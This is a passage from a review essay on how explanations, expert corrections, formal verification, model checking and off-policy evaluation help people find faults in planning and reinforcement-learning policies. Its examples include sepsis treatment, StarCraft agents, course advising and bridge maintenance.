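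*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) studied which kinds of information make clinicians reconsider a plan for treating sepsis. Showing what other clinicians had done, especially if most had chosen the same treatment, led many to question their first choice. Once they were open to alternatives, pointing out the patient's unusual features helped, and risk estimates for different plans helped them compare their options. When a decision seemed straightforward, however, clinicians found the extra information annoying. The study recommends testing whether these kinds of information lead to better decisions. Information about other clinicians' choices would need particular care, because it could also lead doctors to abandon a correct but unusual treatment.

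### Can people check the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2024) offers a reason why so many of these experiments find no benefit. It argues that explanations improve people's decisions only to the extent that they let people verify that the AI's answer is correct. An accurate description of how the AI reached its answer is not enough. Most explanations do not allow this verification, and for some decisions perhaps none could.

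Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) are more optimistic in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit, and accept wrong answers when checking seems like too much work. In their experiments, people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. People accepted fewer wrong answers on difficult mazes when explanations made the AI's answers easier to check. Explanations made little difference on easy mazes, where people could check the answers without help.

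The two arguments are compatible, since an explanation that makes an answer easier to check also helps people verify it. They differ mainly in their implications for designers. If Vasconcelos and colleagues are right, many disappointing results come from explanations that take too much work to use, and better design could fix them. But better design won't be enough when an important decision cannot be verified at all, which Fok and Weld think is often the case.

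Much of the medical evidence fits Fok and Weld's argument. A doctor cannot tell from a list of important measurements whether a dose is right, and such lists did not help in the studies by Jacobs and by Nagendran. Explanations did help in the robot experiment by Sukkerd and colleagues, where participants could work out for themselves which plan was better.

The forecasting experiments show that what people can verify matters. People could easily check the arithmetic in an average of ten numbers, but they could not judge from this whether an average was the right method. For that, they needed to know whether demand was steady.

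The results from Balakrishnan and colleagues are harder to explain with Fok and Weld's argument. A list of inputs does not let anyone verify a demand forecast, yet it reduced errors by a quarter because people could see when they had information that the algorithm lacked. Critical states also helped people decide which of two driving policies to take control from, though people could not verify what either policy would do in a new situation. Stretching "verification" to cover these cases would make it mean something closer to "useful information about when the advice might be wrong", which would make the argument much weaker. A more modest version seems right, which is that an explanation can improve calibrated trust only if it contains something that people can compare with what they already know.

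The effort of checking matters too. The physicians in the simulated ward could see at a glance that a dose was dangerous, so an explanation could add little, as with the easy mazes. People may also decide that an explanation is not worth requesting. Smith School of Business' *Explaining Away AI Insights* describes an experiment in which 363 business students set the price of a holiday rental and received advice to raise or lower it. Only about half asked for an explanation, and they were less likely to ask an AI adviser than a human one. Many of those who asked kept their original price, although all the advice would have increased their expected revenue.

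Mazes are an unusually good case for the more optimistic view, because anyone can follow the suggested path and see whether it reaches the exit. A doctor at the bedside can't check whether a vasopressor will improve a patient's chance of being alive in 90 days, however clearly the system presents its prediction. But the doctor can check whether the system's data show that a surgeon has just drained an abscess, and can judge whether two similar past patients are enough to support an unusual dose.

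## Can explanations help experts find and correct faults?

An expert who vets a policy before anyone uses it has more time than a doctor at the bedside. Explanations might therefore help experts find faults even where they do little for everyday users. Khan also wants a program to repair the model using the recommendations that an expert rejects. Repairing the model is a separate problem from finding faults, because people often know that a decision is wrong without knowing which part of the model caused it.

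### Looking for faults in a game

Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, distinguish failures from faults. A failure is a bad decision that a user can see, and a fault is the mistake in the system's reasoning that caused it. The distinction matters because a system can make a good decision for a bad reason, which will lead to bad decisions later.

The study's 65 participants had played at least ten hours of strategy games but had never taken a class in AI. They watched an agent play a version of StarCraft II in which two sides buy troops to destroy each other's bases. The agent chooses its moves by predicting the positions they could lead to and estimating its chance of winning from each. Participants could see part of this calculation as a tree showing five of the 20 moves the agent had considered.

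At two points in the game, the tree contained ten known faults, five in the predicted positions and five in the estimated chances of winning. The faults had arisen naturally in training, though the researchers exaggerated some that people in pilot tests hardly ever found. In one, the agent predicted that its enemy would gain two soldiers of one type in the next round, though the enemy had only one building that makes them, at a rate of one per round. In another, the agent estimated a 99 per cent chance of winning for one move and 0.1 per cent for a nearly identical one.

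Everyone saw the same tree, but 33 people also followed a structured review that the researchers had adapted from the after-action review, a debriefing method the US Army devised for training exercises. These participants wrote down what the agent had done, why they thought it had done so and what they would change. They then had to finish one row of the tree before starting another, and they could label each problem they found. The other 32 people wrote down only what the agent had done and searched the tree in any order they liked.

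| | Structured review | No structured review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten faults found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that identified a fault | 18% | 12% |

All three differences were significant, and the review helped with both kinds of fault. The review group found about three times as large a share of the faults as the other group. Khanna and colleagues describe its members as almost six times as likely to find any particular fault, but that figure is an odds ratio.

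Even with the review, people missed more than three-quarters of the faults. A developer would also have had to read five or six reports for each one that earned credit, partly because some people reported the same fault several times. The conditions were favourable, since the researchers had told everyone that the agent would lose and asked them to find problems, whereas someone vetting a real policy doesn't know whether it has any.

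The review group also spent longer on the task, which may account for some of its advantage. Everyone saw the explanation, so the experiment cannot show how many faults people would have found without it. It does show that people who are given an explanation and left to use it on their own can miss much of its value.

Participants who did well often checked the agent's arithmetic or compared its predictions with the rules of the game. One noticed that the agent counted nine soldiers when the display showed six. People who labelled problems with a concept, such as "battlefield counting issues", tended to find more faults than people who used labels like "problem2", though better players may just have chosen better labels. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues had seen participants in an earlier study use the agent's predictions to prove it wrong. This fits the argument that explanations help when people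 can verify something in them. Doctors seldom have a rule as definite as the game's rule that one building can't make two soldiers in a round.

Experts also have to choose which decisions to examine. *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (2021) describes how AI experts searched the trees of agents playing this kind of game. They expected to find few faults in early decisions, because a strong agent can recover from an early mistake and so gives all its options similar values. One strategy was to look for sharp drops in the agent's estimated chance of winning, since the agent had probably misjudged something there. This is a quick way to choose among thousands of decisions, but it would miss mistakes that left the estimate high.

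### Has the update made it better?

After a policy is corrected, somebody has to judge whether the correction worked. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied this with 280 people recruited online. The participants watched an agent move around a grid. The agent gained 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for stepping in lava and 0.1 for every step.

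In each of five rounds, participants marked the moves they disagreed with and gave the ones they preferred. A program then searched a small bank of pre-trained policies and chose the one that agreed best with all the corrections so far. Participants decided whether to keep the old policy or accept the new one. The researchers had told them that an update could make the agent worse.

One group saw the two policies side by side on the board where they had just given their corrections, a second group on a random board, and a third on the board where the policies' scores differed most. A fourth group saw no comparison and received every update automatically. In that group, 65 per cent of the updates improved the agent's average score across 18 boards.

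People who saw the board they had corrected recognised only 42.0 per cent of the harmful updates, which is worse than chance. Those who saw the board with the largest difference recognised 72.7 per cent. The first group was better at the narrower task of recognising that an update had helped on the board they had corrected (89.8 per cent against 77.7). They had asked for a change, watched it happen and assumed that the policy had improved everywhere.

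Overall satisfaction with the two kinds of comparison was almost the same, at 4.98 and 4.90 out of 7. People who saw their own board agreed more strongly that the comparison helped them see the effect of their feedback. A designer who relied on these ratings might well have chosen the method that hid most of the harmful updates.

The better method is difficult to use outside an experiment. The program used the correct scoring rule to find the board with the largest difference in score. A designer who had that rule could calculate which policy was better without asking anyone. If the rule was wrong, the program might choose an unhelpful board. One alternative is to show people where the two policies choose different actions, as Amir and colleagues suggested for comparing agents. This doesn't require a scoring rule, but Solomon and colleagues did not test whether it would reveal as many harmful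 updates.

### Stating a rule and listing the exceptions

The participants in these experiments had to find bad decisions by looking at examples. An expert who already knows roughly how a policy should behave could instead describe that behaviour and let a program search for exceptions. Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli (2021), in *Identification of Unexpected Decisions in Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning*, developed a way to do this for systems that cannot observe their state directly. Such a system acts on a belief, which assigns a probability to each state it might be in. The planner they studied runs simulations to choose each action as it is needed, so there is no complete policy to read.

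One of their examples is a robot that follows a path whose segments may be clear, lightly obstructed or heavily obstructed. It earns more by going fast but is then more likely to hit something. An expert might write this rule, leaving two numbers blank:

Go fast if P(clear) ≥ x₁ or P(heavily obstructed) ≤ x₂, where x₁ must be at least 0.9

A program fills in x₁ and x₂ with the values that fit as many of the robot's recorded decisions as possible. It then lists the decisions that break the rule. Some are only close calls, which any simple rule will get wrong. To separate these from real surprises, the program measures how far the robot's belief was from the nearest belief it could find that satisfies the rule. It uses the Hellinger distance between two sets of probabilities, P and Q:

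H(P, Q) = (1/√2) × √( Σ (√Pᵢ − √Qᵢ)² )

This is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if they have no possible state in common.

After the researchers added a third condition under which the robot could go fast, 33 of the 3,500 decisions in a test broke the fitted rule. Four were more than 0.1 from satisfying it. In the worst, the robot went fast though it assigned almost equal probabilities to the three kinds of segment. Most of the other 29 only narrowly broke the rule. In one, the robot put the chance of a clear path at 85 per cent, and the decision would have satisfied the rule if the chance of light obstruction had been 13.2 per cent instead of 12.6. An expert could look at the four largest violations in a few minutes instead of trying to read all 3,500 decisions, which nobody could do carefully.

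The robot's problem was too large to solve exactly, and the researchers could check those results only by hand, so they also used a small problem called Tiger. In it, an agent can open one of two doors. It gains 10 points if it finds the treasure and loses 100 if it finds the tiger. It can also give up 1 point to listen for the tiger, but 15 per cent of the time it hears the tiger behind the wrong door.

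After hearing the tiger once, the agent is 85 per cent sure which door is safe. Opening that door would score 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points on average, so the agent should listen again. If the second sound matches the first, the agent's confidence rises to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 97 per cent, and opening the door would score about 6.7 points on average.

To test their method, Mazzi and colleagues deliberately set one of the planner's parameters too low, which sometimes made it stop searching before finding the best action. In one set of recorded decisions, about a quarter were wrong as a result, yet the program still found almost exactly the right policy: listen at up to 84.7 per cent confidence and open a door at 96.6 per cent or more. The researchers also compared their method with isolation forest, a standard program for finding unusual data points that has no built-in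 knowledge of the tiger problem. The scores below combine the share of wrong decisions each method found with the share of its alarms that were right, and a perfect score is 1.

| Share of decisions that were wrong | Expert's rule | Isolation forest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.04% | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 2% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 24% | 0.98 | 0.44 |

The rule did well even when mistakes were common, while isolation forest relies on their being rare. The expert's main contribution was to require at least 90 per cent confidence before opening a door. Without such fixed limits, the program would fit the rule entirely to the policy's behaviour, and a mistake the policy made consistently could become part of the rule.

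These were all solution errors. The method is less suited to model errors, because the beliefs it checks come from the model. Suppose the agent actually hears the tiger behind the wrong door 30 per cent of the time, but the model still uses 15 per cent. After two sounds that agree, the agent would report 97 per cent confidence and open a door. Its confidence should be only about 84 per cent, and opening a door at that point would lose about 7 points on average. The program would list no exceptions, because every decision would obey the expert's rule.

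### Turning a rejection into a constraint

Once an expert has found a bad recommendation, somebody has to change the model. In *Refining Diagnostic POMDPs with User Feedback*, Khan, Poupart and Agosta (2010) consider systems that help technicians find the cause of a breakdown by recommending which test to run next. A bad recommendation might come from wrong probabilities, wrong rewards or a missing connection between two parts of the model. The technician may not know which, and may have no time to discuss it. But if the technician ignores the recommendation and runs another test, the system learns which test an expert would choose.

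*Iterative Model Refinement of Recommender MDPs Based on Expert Feedback*, by Khan, Poupart and Agosta (2013), turns each of these choices into a constraint on the model. If the expert would choose action a* in state s, then a* must be worth at least as much as any other action:

Q(s, a*) ≥ Q(s, a), for every other action a

The program then looks for transition probabilities that satisfy all the constraints. To measure how close it is, it adds a margin, δ:

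maximise δ, subject to Q(s, a*) ≥ Q(s, a) + δ for every correction and every other action a

If δ is negative, the model still scores at least one of the expert's choices below an alternative. Once δ reaches 0, every expert choice scores at least as well as the alternatives.

Suppose an adviser tells the student in the two-term example to take Survey instead of Foundations. Let p be the pass rate in Foundations and q the pass rate in Advanced. As long as Advanced remains the better choice next term for those who can take it, Foundations is worth:

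10p + 40pq + 9(1 − p) = 9 + p + 40pq

Survey is worth 18, so the program has to find values of p and q that bring the value of Foundations down to 18 or less. This is difficult because the term 40pq multiplies two unknown probabilities. Pass rates of 60 per cent in Foundations and 30 per cent in Advanced would work, because they make Foundations worth 16.8. Rates of 20 and 90 per cent would also work, making it worth 16.4. But halfway between these solutions, at 40 and 60 per cent, Foundations is worth 19.0, and the model's result again conflicts with the adviser's judgement.

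Such a problem is non-convex. In a convex problem, every point between two solutions is also a solution, so a program can improve its answer step by step without getting stuck on a wrong one. Here it can get stuck, and longer plans make this worse because they multiply more probabilities together.

### Changing one level at a time

Khan and colleagues avoid the multiplication by changing only some of the probabilities at once. In their diagnostic problems, repeating a test never changes its result, so the system never returns to an earlier state. They can therefore sort the states into levels by how many results the system already has. Any sequence of tests passes through each level once and uses one probability from it. If they change the probabilities at only one level and hold the rest fixed, the action values become weighted sums of the probabilities being changed. Finding the largest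 δ is then a linear program, which computers can solve quickly and exactly.

The program solves this for the first level, keeps the new probabilities, moves on to the next level and repeats the whole cycle until δ stops rising. In the student's case, the two levels are the two terms. Suppose that only p and q can change, and that p must stay between 40 and 90 per cent and q between 30 and 90. (The published method requires only that the probabilities be valid, but limits make the example more realistic.) Starting with Advanced, the program would do this:

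| Step | Pass rate in Foundations | Pass rate in Advanced | Value of Foundations | δ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 70% | 80% | 32.1 | −14.1 |
| Change Advanced only | 70% | 30% | 18.1 | −0.1 |
| Change Foundations only | 40% | 30% | 14.2 | +3.8 |

With p fixed at 0.7, the value of Foundations is 9.7 + 28q, so the program lowers q as far as it can. With q fixed at 0.3, the value is 9 + 13p, so the program lowers p as far as it can. Each step solves a simple problem, and δ never falls because the program can always leave the probabilities unchanged.

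It may still stop below 0 even when a solution exists, so Khan and colleagues restart it several times from random probabilities and keep the best result. If the expert's choices contradict one another, the program returns the model with the smallest violation.

In the last step of the example, lowering the pass rate in Foundations to 69 per cent would have satisfied the adviser. The program lowered it to 40 per cent because it maximises the margin, and the calculation does not reward staying close to the original figures.

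When a problem has too many states to handle level by level, the program groups the probabilities by test, since each test happens at most once in any sequence. It estimates the action values from random simulations.

### Did the refined models improve?

Khan and colleagues judged the refined models by the number of states in which the refined policy chose the right action, the policy's value in the true model, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the refined and true probabilities. This divergence is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

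In the first experiments, the researchers randomly generated a true model with four possible tests and used the best actions in some of its states as the expert's corrections. With more corrections, the refined models improved on all three measures.

A second set of experiments, on a diagnostic problem with four tests and four possible causes, was more worrying. When the model stored separate probabilities for every state and action, the refined version satisfied the expert's corrections but was less accurate than the original model. A factored model did better because it describes how each test result depends on a few others and uses the same probabilities in many states, so a correction in one state improves the predictions in related states. Without that structure, the program can satisfy the expert by changing isolated probabilities that have no sensible connection with the rest of the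 model.

The largest evaluation used records of technicians diagnosing faults in manufacturing equipment over seven weeks. The records covered 157 sessions, but only 20 included more than two tests, and they yielded 32 corrections. The part of the model that these corrections affected had 54 tests and 30 causes in seven separate networks, the largest with more than 14 million states. Khan and colleagues report that even a small number of corrections moved the model closer to the true one.

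Nobody knew the true model of the equipment, so the researchers sampled 100 models that agreed with all 32 of the technicians' choices and treated those as the truth. Then they gave the program some of the 32 choices and measured whether its model moved towards the sampled ones. The results show that the method can make a model more like others that agree with the technicians, and that it can handle a problem of realistic size. Because the test assumed that the technicians were right, it can't show whether the refined model predicted faults in the factory any better.

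The experiments also left out explanations. The corrections came from a known model or from logs of technicians' actions, so no expert read an explanation, rejected it and supplied a better action. Khan's thesis proposes both explanation and correction, but tests them separately. It is still unknown whether explanations lead experts to give more or better corrections.

### One rejection, two repairs

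When the spare-parts merchants changed a demand forecast, they identified which number was wrong. An expert who only rejects an action doesn't identify the wrong number, so the program has to infer it. Khan and colleagues narrow the possibilities by assuming that the reward function is right, which means the program always changes the probabilities.

Suppose again that the adviser recommends Survey. We could make the model recommend it too by lowering the pass rate in Advanced from 80 to 25 per cent, or by leaving the pass rates alone and lowering the value of passing Advanced from 40 points to 12.

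| Model | Foundations now | Survey now | Foundations if 90% pass Advanced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 32.1 | 18 | 34.9 |
| Lower pass rate in Advanced | 16.7 | 18 | 34.9 |
| Lower value of Advanced | 16.4 | 18 | 17.3 |

Both repairs satisfy the adviser. They also give the same advice in all three states of the model, because under either repair a student who has passed Foundations should still take Advanced next term. Further questions about which course to take therefore could not distinguish them.

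If the university introduced tutoring that got 90 per cent of students through Advanced, the first model would recommend Foundations and the second would still recommend Survey. A policy can therefore match an expert's choices in every state while the model behind it is wrong, and nobody will notice until the model has to predict something new.

Choosing the wrong repair can also harm other people. If the adviser recommended Survey because this student has no interest in Advanced, the 80 per cent pass rate was correct. Khan and colleagues' method would replace it with a false rate that nobody had observed. Other students, including those who need Advanced for their degree, would then get advice based on that rate.

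Inverse reinforcement learning instead assumes that the probabilities are right and changes the rewards. This is mathematically easier because the action values are linear in the rewards. But Khan points out that setting every reward to zero would be consistent with any expert's choices, because all actions would then be worth the same. Researchers therefore have to add further preferences, such as favouring rewards that make departures from the expert's policy lose as much value as possible, and these preferences affect the answer. Khan leaves refining probabilities and rewards together for future work.

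Data can rule out some of the wrong repairs. If the university's records show that 800 of 1,000 students passed Advanced, a model with a 25 per cent pass rate is hard to defend. In an earlier chapter, Khan refined Bayesian networks, which model how causes and test results depend on one another but do not plan ahead. On the manufacturing records, combining the technicians' choices with data eventually worked better than using either alone. The 2013 method uses only the choices, and Khan and colleagues suggest adding data later. Data would help least with rare faults, which have few records and were the main reason for asking experts.

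### When the expert is wrong

The method also assumes that the expert's choice is the best one. An organisation usually optimises a policy because it hopes to do better than its experts, so some of them will see each improvement as a mistake. If Zara had refined its pricing model in this way, each of the managers' unnecessary markdowns would have become a constraint. The program would have changed the demand forecasts until the managers' old habit looked like the best policy, and Zara would probably have lost the gain in revenue.

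Khan and colleagues suggested in 2010 that experts should review any conflicting corrections. This offers no protection against a habit that the experts share, because they will not contradict one another. The calculation can also hide a real contradiction. Suppose one adviser recommends Survey and another recommends Foundations for students with the same record. The program can fit both recommendations by making the two courses worth exactly the same, for instance by lowering the pass rate in Advanced to about 30 per cent. The margin δ would then be 0, which counts as full agreement.

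The two advisers may both have been right, because one student wanted to take Advanced and the other did not. Changing a pass rate cannot fix a model that leaves out students' interests. The 2010 proposal allows adding missing connections to a model when changing its numbers is not enough, but the 2013 method changes only probabilities. This is a serious limitation in course advising, where most of the Waterloo students' remaining objections came from missing information.

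Khan and colleagues see an advantage in letting experts correct a model without thinking about its parameters. This saves time, but it removes a chance to catch a bad repair. Before accepting a change, the program could show the adviser that it was about to lower the pass rate in Advanced from 80 to 25 per cent. The adviser, or a lecturer who teaches the course, would probably know at once that this was wrong, and could explain that the student simply wasn't interested in the course.

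## What can proof and statistical testing establish, and what is left to explanation?

A lecturer can see that a 25 per cent pass rate is wrong, but cannot check the billions of action values that a program calculates from it. Computers can check those values, and statistical tests can compare a policy with what happened to real patients or customers. Each kind of check misses some errors, and people need explanations to find many of them.

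### Proving that the solver works

In *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes*, Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2023) wrote MDP solvers and proved them correct with Isabelle/HOL, a program for building mathematical proofs. Every proof step must pass through a small core program, so a bug elsewhere in Isabelle can block a proof but cannot let a false one through. The proofs cover working backwards from the last decision, value iteration, and several faster methods. For one fast version of value iteration, they corrected a mistake in a standard textbook's proof and had to change the method's last step to prove that its policies were close to optimal.

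Most software rounds its numbers, and the rounding errors can build up. The verified solvers can avoid this by using exact fractions, but these get longer with every round and slow the calculation down. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz therefore let a fast, unverified program do most of the work and give its values to a verified solver, which applies the Bellman equation once more. The resulting policy is within ε of the best possible value if no state's value changes by as much as:

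ε(1 − γ) / 2γ

With γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.05, the limit is about 0.0013.

For example, this catches a solution error for the shop that should order 80 items a day. Every day is alike, so there is only one state. With γ = 0.95, earning 320 a day for ever is worth 320 / 0.05 = 6,400. Suppose the fast program tries only orders of 0, 50 and 100, and returns 6,000, the value of earning 300 a day. The verified solver tries every order and calculates that ordering 80 is worth 320 + (0.95 × 6,000) = 6,020. The value has changed by 20, far more than the limit, so the solver keeps calculating. If the fast program had returned 6,400, the extra step would have given 320 + (0.95 × 6,400) = 6,400, and the solver would have stopped.

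The researchers tried 47 standard problems, with a limit of four hours and 4 gigabytes of memory for each. Verified value iteration with exact fractions solved 24 on its own and 40 when the fast program ran first. It solved neither of the two academic advising problems on its own, but solved one with the fast program's help.

These solvers store every state separately, so a model with 117.4 million states, like the Waterloo course adviser, would probably be too big for them. The program that reads the problem from a file is also unverified. If it misread a pass rate, the solver would produce a correct proof, but for a different problem from the one in the file.

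The same is true of any model error. If the shop's model wrongly capped demand at 60, the extra step would give 300 + (0.95 × 6,000) = 6,000, and the solver would certify the order of 60.

### Calculating what a policy will do

Once a policy fixes the action in every state, only chance affects what happens next, and the MDP becomes a Markov chain. A model checker can then calculate the probability of any event described in terms of the model's states, including events that the reward function does not account for.

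Suppose the student in the two-term example wants to know the chance of passing nothing in either term. Let h(s) be that chance from state s. It is 0 once the student has passed a course, and in earlier states it is the average over what may happen next:

h(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) h(s′), summing over all next states s′

A student who fails Foundations takes Seminar, which 10 per cent of students fail, so h is 0.1 in that state. At the start, h is (0.7 × 0) + (0.3 × 0.1) = 0.03. If the student took Survey first, h would be 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

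The recommended course therefore triples the chance of finishing with no passes. Foundations still earns the most points on average, so this is not a solution error. But a student who would lose a scholarship by failing both courses would know that the points were wrong for them.

### Three bridges

Model checking also works on a neural network's policy, because it requires only the action the network chooses in each state it can reach. *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) uses a program of the same name to check a network trained to maintain three bridges for 20 years. Each year, the network receives the condition of each bridge on the US inspection scale, from 9 (excellent) to 0 (failed). For each bridge, it chooses to do nothing, carry out minor or major maintenance, or replace the bridge, within a budget that refills every four years. It earns a reward for each year that all three bridges survive,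 minus a penalty for spending.

Under this policy, the chance that a bridge fails within 20 years is 3.55 per cent. This figure is exact for the model, whereas simulation would only estimate it. A check of the full MDP showed that failures can be avoided altogether. Gross describes 3.55 per cent as slightly above the minimum, but a 1 in 28 chance of failure seems high. The gap suggests a solution error but doesn't quite prove one, because the reward also depends on cost, so the safest policy might not earn the most reward.

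Gross then investigated why the network acted as it did. One test gave it a false date, so it always acted as if it were in the last four years. The chance of failure rose to 7.5 per cent. The network had learned to cut back on maintenance towards the end, because failures after year 20 carried no penalty.

Verifying the solver would not have revealed this problem, because the fault is in the model. The model stops after 20 years, although people will go on driving over the bridges, so even the best policy for it may neglect the bridges in the final year.

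Another test measured how strongly the network's choices responded to small changes in each of its seven inputs. When bridge 2 was in poor condition and the others were sound, the network still responded more to the condition of bridge 1 than to that of bridge 2. When bridge 3 was in poor condition instead, its condition ranked only sixth among the seven inputs. Gross suggested retraining the network with a design that treats the bridges alike, but did not test whether this would prevent any failures.

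Gross also found that substituting major maintenance for every full replacement left the 3.55 per cent unchanged, and concluded that replacement is unnecessary. A bridge engineer might instead reasonably suspect that the model overstates the benefits of major maintenance, since its deterioration rates are artificial. For the same reason, the 3.55 per cent is not evidence about real bridges.

Kinská and colleagues use a model checker to limit how much value their small decision trees lose. They argue that explaining a policy also helps to validate the model behind it. The bridge study supports this, because its most useful discovery was about the model's 20-year limit.

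### Scoring a policy on old records

Checking whether a model matches the world requires comparing it with data. Off-policy evaluation, which produced the AI Clinician's scores, estimates a policy's value from records of other people's decisions.

Suppose doctors chose between two drugs at random, giving drug A to 80 patients and drug B to 20, and 15 of the 20 who received B survived. A new policy would give everyone drug B. To estimate its survival rate, we give each patient who received B a weight of five, because the policy always gives B and doctors gave it only a fifth of the time. Patients who received A get a weight of zero. The estimated survival rate is (15 × 5) / 100 = 75 per cent.

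When treatment takes several steps, the weight of a patient's record is a product:

w = Π π(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ), multiplying over all steps t

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy would choose the treatment the patient received, and b(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that doctors would choose it. If the policy recommends only one treatment for each patient state, the weight falls to 0 as soon as the patient receives a different one.

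Very few patients may have received the recommended treatment at every step. The sepsis patients studied by Gottesman and colleagues had 13 treatment steps on average. If doctors choose the recommended dose half the time, only one patient in 8,192 will receive it 13 times in a row, and that patient will have a weight of 8,192. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched the treatment of only 167 of the 3,855 test patients at every step, and those patients had unusually short stays.

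Researchers measure this problem with the effective sample size:

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

If four patients have weights of 97, 1, 1 and 1, the effective sample size is 10,000 / 9,412, or about 1.06, so the estimate is hardly better than one based on a single patient.

Large databases do not solve this. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), which evaluated drug treatment after strokes, had 44,894 patients but an effective sample size of only 93.6. That is 0.21 per cent of the patients, while the minimum under a common rule of thumb is 10 per cent. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) reports an effective sample size of 1.9 out of 500 for its main policy, with two-thirds of the total weight on one patient.

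To allow for this problem, Sun and Tang considered the effective sample size as well as the estimated value when they chose among their sepsis policies. This favours policies that stay close to what doctors already do, a restriction that Gottesman and colleagues also recommend. Any improvement that researchers can confirm from old records is therefore likely to be modest.

Other methods use a model to fill in the missing outcomes, which makes the estimates steadier but can make them too optimistic. In the sepsis data from Gottesman and colleagues, a policy under which every patient survived and stayed the usual length of time would have scored about 50 points. The model's estimate for its own policy was about 70, which would require every patient to survive and stay about half as long as usual.

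Comparing estimates from two methods can expose some problems. In the stroke study, two estimates of the policy's improvement differed by 0.055, more than the 0.02 that the researchers allowed. After they adjusted the reward for confounding (differences between patients that affect both treatment and outcome), the gap fell to 0.007. But *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that the assumptions the methods share still need to be examined when the estimates agree. For example, if both methods assume that the records include everything that influenced the doctors, and the records leave something out, the estimates can agree and both be wrong.

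### Showing experts the records that matter

If an estimate depends on a few records, an expert can look at those records. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, developed a way to find them. A transition is one step in a patient's record: the patient's condition, the treatment and the condition that followed. Its influence is the share by which the estimate would change without it:

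influence of j = |v₋ⱼ − v| / |v|

Here v is the estimated value of the policy and v₋ⱼ is the estimate without transition j. In the two-drug example, removing the record of one survivor would leave 14 survivors out of 19. The estimate would fall from 75 to about 74 per cent, an influence of less than 2 per cent.

The researchers show experts any transition with an influence above 5 per cent and ask whether it is typical of how patients respond. If it isn't, the researchers can correct or remove the record, limit the conclusion to patients whose estimates do not depend on it, or reject the estimate. No expert is needed when an influential transition leads to a condition in which no similar patient received the recommended treatment, because the records then cannot show what the policy would have achieved.

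Researchers tested the method in a cancer simulator, where they knew the right answer. It flagged nothing when the estimate was within 1 per cent of the truth, and it found a dead end of this kind when too little data had led to an error of 38 per cent. In two other cases, an expert was needed to judge the flagged transitions. They followed the expected course of the disease in the case with an error of 8 per cent, and came from very unusual patients in the case with an error of 23 per cent.

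The team also tried the method on 346 intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. It flagged six of 6,863 transitions. The most striking had an influence of 29 per cent. The patient's blood pressure had apparently dropped sharply, but nobody had treated it. An intensive-care doctor checked the surrounding hours and found the patient alert, with normal urine output and otherwise stable blood pressure. The doctor concluded that the reading was either a measurement error or a brief, unimportant dip. In another flagged transition, a patient suddenly deteriorated but treatment appeared only at the next step, which the doctor attributed to a wrong time stamp. After the team corrected these two records, neither transition was influential.

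This is a good use of an expert's time, because six records are few enough to examine carefully and the doctor could compare them with how patients normally behave. However, only one doctor took part, and the policy's true value for these patients was unknown, so the study can't show how much the corrections improved the estimate.

The method also misses errors that affect many records slightly. In the shop, the sales record is wrong in the same way on every busy day. Removing any one of those days would barely change the estimate, so an expert would never see them.

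### Trials in use

*Beyond Prediction* (2025), a review of reinforcement learning in healthcare, explains that researchers rely on old records because testing a policy live is rarely feasible when it could harm patients. A hospital can reduce the risk by running the policy silently first. The policy's recommendations are recorded from live data, but doctors do not see them and treat patients as usual.

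Silent running can reveal faults that are easy to miss in old records. For example, a database may list a blood test under the time when a nurse took the sample, although the result arrived two hours later. A policy trained on that database would rely on results that doctors do not yet have. The hospital can also ask experts to review the cases in which the doctors and the policy disagreed. Since the doctors never saw the policy's advice, it cannot have influenced their choices.

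But silent running can't show whether the policy's advice would have worked better, because every outcome follows from what the doctors did. If the shop's software silently recommended 80 items while the shop kept stocking 60, the till would still record at most 60 sales.

A controlled roll-out puts the advice into use for a random selection of patients, wards or shops and compares them with the rest. The car-parts retailer's experiment, which ignored merchants' overrides in randomly chosen stores, worked similarly. If the shop stocked 80 items on randomly chosen days, it would soon sell more than 60 on some of them, which is impossible under its model. Those days would also earn 320 on average, though the model had predicted 260.

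Yet nothing in the model would give a reason to try 80. Someone like the shop manager would have to think of it, after an explanation had shown them what the model assumes about demand.

Trials need many patients when the outcome is rare. Suppose 5 per cent of patients die under normal care and a policy would reduce this to 4 per cent. A trial would need about 6,700 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If 1 per cent of patients were of an unusual type, each group would include only about 67 of them, and the policy could give them terrible advice without changing the overall result much.

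A trial in which doctors can reject the advice also tests the doctors and the policy together. If they reject the most dangerous recommendations, the results may look good even though the policy would be unsafe on its own. A trial cannot show that the policy's goal is wrong if the researchers measure success by that goal. For example, an advising trial that counted completed degree requirements would treat Foundations as a success for a student who never wanted to take Advanced.

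### The US rule on independent review

In the United States, an explanation can help determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a piece of medical software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that advises health professionals from the legal definition of a medical device. FDA published its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on 6 January 2026 to update a 2022 version, and re-issued it on 29 January (Faruq and Deoras, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA presentation, 2026).

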